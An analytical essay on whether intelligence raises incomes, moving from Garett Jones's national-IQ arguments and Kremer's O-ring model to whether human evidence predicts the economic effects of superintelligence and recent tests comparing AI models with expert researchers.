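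Cooperation is Jones's second channel. He collected dozens of American experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly if neither cheats the other. At universities where the average student scored 100 points higher on the SAT, players cooperated 5% to 8% more. In later unpublished experiments, a pair's average IQ mattered five times as much as one player's IQ, which is the kind of group effect his theory depends on. Jones suggests that the same habits help political parties accept defeat and keep armies from staging coups.

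Alexander doubts that conclusions about two-player games apply to whole countries. In a repeated game between two people, cheating soon brings retaliation. But an official who takes bribes gains personally, while the damage is spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know who caused it, so a clever and selfish official might well take the money.

The third channel is policy. Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller found that Americans who did better on a vocabulary test were more likely to share economists' support for markets and free trade, and that the test predicted these views better than education did. Jones infers that abler electorates choose better policies. This follows only if economists are right about policy and the pattern holds abroad. Jones notes that in the poorest countries the link between skill and support for trade is weaker and may reverse. The average voter may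 also matter less than the people in charge, since *Hive Mind* reports that the scores of a country's top 5% predicted its protection of property rights better than the national average did. The book adds a fifth channel, imitation, through which people pick up patience and cooperation from their neighbours.

### Production that one mistake can ruin

The remaining channel comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, even though thousands of other parts worked. Kremer considers a product that takes *n* tasks to make, each done by one worker. A worker's quality, *q*, is the fraction of the product's potential value that survives that worker's task, on average. Someone with a *q* of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Expected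 output is:

output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here *k* is capital, *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Most importantly, the formula multiplies the qualities together.

With six workers, output rises by 1% if one of them improves by 1%, and by about 6% if all six do (1.01^6 ≈ 1.06). So an employer who hires one better worker sees a much smaller effect than a country whose whole workforce improves. If firms also respond by installing more equipment, and capital gets a third of income, the 6% rise becomes about 9%.

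Because workers' qualities multiply, firms also have a reason to put similar workers together. Jones gives an example of four workers, two with a quality of 1 and two with 0.5, who work in pairs. If each good worker joins a weak one, the two pairs produce 0.5 each, or 1 in total. If workers of the same quality pair up, the pairs produce 1 and 0.25, or 1.25 in total. Kremer shows that competition for staff leads to this sorting.

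But sorting is a problem for Jones's explanation, which requires small pay gaps within countries. If workers team up with equals, a team of six who are each 10% less reliable than top workers produces only 0.9^6, or 53%, as much as a top team, and their pay falls accordingly. Kremer's model therefore predicts large gaps.

His solution is to add a second type of work, which he calls the foolproof sector. It includes jobs such as gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting, in which two mediocre workers can replace one excellent one. Someone who is 10% less able produces and earns 10% less in these jobs, which is far better than joining a weak O-ring team. Highly skilled workers can do either kind of work, so foolproof jobs have to pay them as much as they could earn in an O-ring team. A country with very reliable top workers therefore pays its gardeners well. If even the best workers make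 more mistakes, O-ring pay falls sharply, which lowers pay in the foolproof sector too.

In Jones's simulation, the best workers have a quality of 0.7 in the poor country and 1.0 in the rich one, a gap he equates with 30 IQ points. Income per head differs 32-fold between the countries, but within each country the less skilled earn only 10% less than the most skilled. A worker in the poor country earns 3% as much as an identical twin in the rich one. This is consistent with the large pay rises migrants receive, but it doesn't test the theory, because Jones set the number of tasks at 3.8 to produce the 32-fold gap and assumed that one IQ point equals 1% of quality. Caplan, in Bet On It's *Coolest Macro Paper I've Seen in Years*, called the model compelling, if stylized.

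Reviewing *Hive Mind* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson called the model fragile and raised a broader objection. If an able worker makes colleagues more productive, rival employers should bid for that worker until pay reflects the benefit. Landlords and clubs could also offer discounts to people whom others want nearby. Spillovers inside a firm or neighbourhood should then show up in individual incomes, so they cannot explain why the national figure is six times larger. Hanson thinks the extra effect most plausibly comes through government, since no market rewards a voter for being well informed. His argument assumes that employers can tell who helps whom, which is often hard, but it makes Jones's case depend more on politics, where the evidence comes mainly from laboratory games and American opinion surveys.

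### Wealth, institutions and test scores

All these channels run from ability to income. Alexander's main complaint about *Hive Mind* was that Jones had not ruled out the reverse. Richer countries can afford better food, schools and clean water, all of which may raise test scores. Jones himself collects much of the evidence for this. Lead may have lowered the average child's score in one Philippine sample by about 15 points, and in studies from rich countries, an extra year of schooling adds an estimated 1 to 4 points. At that rate, a country with five fewer years of schooling would score 5 to 20 points lower for that reason alone, although some of the difference might reflect familiarity with tests more than reasoning ability.

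Jones replies that East Asian countries already scored above 100 around 1960, when much of the region was poor, so wealth cannot have produced their high scores. In *Cognitive Ability and Technology Diffusion*, he used only scores from before 1970 and found that they still predicted productivity growth between 1960 and 1995.

The first reply depends on the quality of the early scores. Lyman Stone points out that the database has Singapore rising from 97 to 123 and Hong Kong from 105 to 114. Either scores really rose that much as the two places grew rich, or the early scores are too unreliable to support the argument. The second reply, which covers 25 countries at most, makes it less likely that growth after 1970 raised the scores, but good schools or good government could have raised both scores and growth.

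Institutions are the most obvious candidate for such a common cause. In Jones's data for 2000, China was the clearest exception to the pattern, with an average IQ of 105 but low income. Its later growth fits the view that ability raises income once policy allows it, but it also means policy could hold back income for decades while scores stayed high. Kremer cites a similar case from the early twentieth century, when one New England cotton mill worker did as much as nearly six Japanese workers with the same equipment. Japan is now among the highest-scoring countries in Lynn's data, so its mills' low productivity did not come from a permanent lack of ability.

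Some of the 21 extra variables in the growth regressions measure political conditions, such as openness to trade and the frequency of coups, but each regression includes only three of the 21. National IQ also correlates strongly with the World Bank's ranking of business regulation. Jones takes this as a sign that more able populations build better institutions. But the same correlation would appear if good institutions made countries rich, and wealth then improved their children's schooling and health.

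### How much of the 6% is ability?

The pay of immigrants who work under the same conditions directly supports about one of the six percentage points. Extra capital might add another half a point. The other four and a half points could come from cooperation and better policy, from the effect of wealth on scores, or from institutions with other origins, and no regression on a few dozen countries can show how much each contributes. Jones (2011) concedes in *IQ and national productivity* that such regressions "cannot fully test this hypothesis".

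The evidence therefore best supports a total effect of 1% to 1.5% per point. An effect of about 2% or 3% would not be surprising if government depends on the ability of voters and officials as much as Jones believes, but nobody has measured how much it does. The full 6% would require wealth and institutions to contribute almost nothing of their own, which is hard to reconcile with China in 2000 or the Japanese cotton mills.

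## Do these estimates tell us what superintelligence would achieve?

Superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People on the online forum LessWrong have argued about its effects for years, using evidence about humans on both sides. Sceptics say that if each extra IQ point were worth more than the last, people with extreme IQs would control vast wealth and power. They see no sign of this and conclude that returns diminish above an IQ of about 130 or 140. Others cite studies of high achievers as evidence that returns accelerate.

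### What the human evidence can show

The sceptics overlook how rare extremely able people are. The AI researcher François Chollet made a well-known version of their argument in a 2017 essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2018). He saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. He noted that Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson 124, and he doubted that many of the roughly 50,000 people above 170 would ever achieve even a tenth of what Watson did.

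On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, only about 12,000 living people would score 170 or more, while some 700 million would score between 120 and 140. If each member of the higher group were 1,000 times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make over 50 times as many. A list of famous scientists with IQs in the 120s is therefore compatible with very steep returns. Extremely able people may also not want power; one commenter asked whether having power would have helped Einstein think about physics.

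The case for accelerating returns has problems too. A LessWrong commenter cited Zagorsky's study of American incomes as showing "exponential" returns at high IQs. But Zagorsky's abstract reports a fixed dollar gain per IQ point, which is a linear relationship, and a fixed gain is a smaller percentage of income as income rises. The only curved relationship the abstract mentions is between IQ and financial distress.

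The same commenter pointed out that a few exceptional scientists produce most high-impact research. This supports accelerating returns to intelligence only if intelligence is what sets those scientists apart. The physicist William Shockley proposed that research output depends on the product of several abilities, such as choosing good problems and persevering with them. Someone 10% better at each of eight such abilities would produce 1.1^8, or about 2.1 times, as much, so small advantages in many traits can create a large gap in output. The commenter's other example, the study of mathematically precocious youth, is better evidence that more ability still helps at the top of the range, though not that each point helps more than the last.

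Even perfect data on humans would support a conclusion about AI only under four assumptions:

- IQ tests measure the ability that AI would have more of.
- People's pay matches what they contribute.
- The relationship continues beyond the human range.
- Adding one abler person to an unchanged world is like running many fast copies of an AI.

### Test scores and pay

A short puzzle test can predict a person's pay because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking them on a single scale of intelligence, since an excellent IQ test score does not guarantee broad ability. By mid-2026 the best models scored about 125 on puzzles kept off the internet, according to the TrackingAI project. At 1.4% per point, a person with that score would earn about 40%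 more than average. But nobody would have predicted from that score that an AI model would disprove the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, as one did in 2026, according to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion.

Pay can also understate or overstate a person's contribution. It leaves out the spillovers that Jones emphasises, but it includes gains from outperforming rivals. A trader who is right slightly more often than rivals can make a fortune, much of it at their expense. If all traders improved equally, most of that private gain would disappear. The pay slope could therefore understate the value of intelligence in research and overstate it in trading.

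### Beyond the human range

Suppose the relationship did continue to an IQ of 200. The answer would depend heavily on which estimate and which equation we extended:

| Assumption | Outcome at IQ 200, relative to IQ 100 |
|---|---|
| Each point adds 1.4% of average income | 2.4 times |
| Each point multiplies income by 1.014 | 4 times |
| Each point multiplies output per head by 1.06 | about 340 times |

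We cannot use the American pay data to choose between the first two rows. The third row extrapolates from a gap between countries, and much of that gap may have causes other than ability.

None of these estimates is a forecast of what superintelligence would achieve, because IQ measures how a person ranks against other people. On the bell curve, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200. If we ranked everyone alive, the top person would score about 195. The physicist Stephen Hsu has estimated that a person with every favourable genetic variant might be up to 25 SDs above average, which a LessWrong commenter converted to an IQ of 475. Another commenter replied that no test could distinguish such a person from someone 10 or 15 SDs above average, since there would be nobody to rank them against. For the same reason, an IQ score couldn't show how far an AI that outperforms everyone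 is above humans.

A change of scale can also turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. In this invented example, the same four people have scores on the IQ scale and on another scale that measures problem-solving ability directly:

| IQ | Income | Gain from last 15 IQ points | Score on other scale | Gain per unit on other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | | 10 | |
| 115 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 14 | $2,500 |
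| 130 | $58,000 | $8,000 | 16 | $4,000 |
| 145 | $64,000 | $6,000 | 17 | $6,000 |

The same incomes can show diminishing returns to IQ and increasing returns to another score that measures the same ability on a different scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a real example from chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some questions don't depend on the choice of scale, such as whether an AI could find a cure for a given disease within a year.

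### One able person and a million copies

A wage reflects what one more worker adds while the number of similar workers stays about the same, but AI developers can copy a system as often as their computing power allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. The millionth copy may add less than the first if it duplicates other copies' work or has to wait to use the same laboratory, though a million copies together can also attempt projects that no individual could.

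Smith argues that AI could bring huge gains even if intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Companies can add AI capacity by building data centres, whereas the supply of human minds depends on births. AI could also learn the unwritten tricks of skilled workers by processing sensor data from factories. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, whose employees make extremely precise mirrors using knowledge that no single employee has. More speculatively, AI might exploit what Smith calls "cloud laws", patterns in nature too complex for people to grasp. Language is his main evidence that such patterns exist, but it may be an unusual case, because people created it and left vast amounts of text to learn from.

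Copying and speed help less when something else is scarce. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared intelligence to an air force's pilots, who add little once the planes run out (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, lists the limiting factors as slow experiments, missing data, complex systems, human constraints and physical laws.

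Suppose developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the total from 10 years to about 8, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If better thinking also halves the time needed for trials, the total falls to about 4 years, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around the other constraints over time, without removing them completely. Pay data cannot show how far this would go, because human workers face much the same constraints whatever their IQ.

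### How close are people to the limit?

Chollet has a newer argument that doesn't depend on IQ scores. In March 2026 posts quoted by Smith, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further improvements are small once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet thinks smart humans are not quite at the bound, and that they can get many of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, from external tools.

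Some tasks clearly have such a bound. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and its tosses are otherwise random, no mind can predict them correctly more than 73% of the time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this example, for a different purpose, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He also points to Go, which the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play far better than any human. People were still far below the bound in Go after centuries of study.

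Small improvements near a bound can also matter a great deal. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without error. If accuracy rises to 99.9%, the worker has the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long without error.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, apply the idea of a limit to specific tasks. They believe that many important outcomes contain "irreducible error", meaning randomness that no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to this limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts their claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has refuted or soon will. Even if they are right about elections, that is little evidence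 of a similar limit in engineering, where people can choose designs that behave predictably.

Yudkowsky's own case for large returns starts from human evolution. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) observes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The later step should have taken far longer if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more evolutionary work than the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". In his reply to Chollet, he adds that humans can reshape the world in ways that chimpanzees cannot recognise as strategies.

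The human advantage over other animals is good evidence that returns to intelligence don't collapse below the human level. It is weaker evidence about returns above that level, and some of the advantage comes from language and culture accumulated over thousands of generations. Evolution stopping at our level isn't evidence of a limit, because larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous, and neither constraint applies to computers.

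### Using intelligence and improving it

All the human estimates concern the return to using intelligence. Predictions of runaway progress also depend on the return to research that improves AI. Either return can be high while the other is low. For example, if AI research stalled, existing systems could still do a great deal of valuable work.

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which progress dies out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size and accelerates if it leads to more than one. In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected decreasing returns to intelligence to make the effect of this feedback smaller than many people imagine. But the feedback also depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, which we can't learn from the wages of able people.

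Differences between people are also a poor guide to that difficulty. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) quotes an argument about harmful mutations, which enter the population in every generation. If they impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence whether or not the basic design of the brain is easy to improve. The gap between an average person and a genius may partly reflect how many faults each brain has.

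Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the return to AI research directly. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. Progress accelerates by itself only if the returns on both exceed 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles each. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% ranges, 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, both extend below 1. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, either of which could prevent the acceleration.

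### AI compared with expert researchers

Experiments can test AI systems directly instead of relying on evidence from human pay. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They built eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and had a separate AI write all the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the experts' best attempt on each task as the standard.

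Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing time as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their salaries. Judging contributions by price would therefore have ranked the AI below the experts, even though it used computing time more efficiently. The result also bears on Amodei's argument, because choosing better experiments got more out of computing time, which is a scarce input.

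Jaffe and Sherburn also compared efficiency with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. This is probably the closest AI counterpart to a return per IQ point. Among leading models released since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, or about 16% per point. Before then, each doubling took 15.7 points, or about 4.5% per point. Returns on this measure have risen steeply, but the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration, so even here the answer depends on the measure.

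The tasks were also easier to score than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few tasks. They found no fundamentally new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the comparison covers skilled use of known methods and doesn't show how AI and people would compare at inventing new ones.
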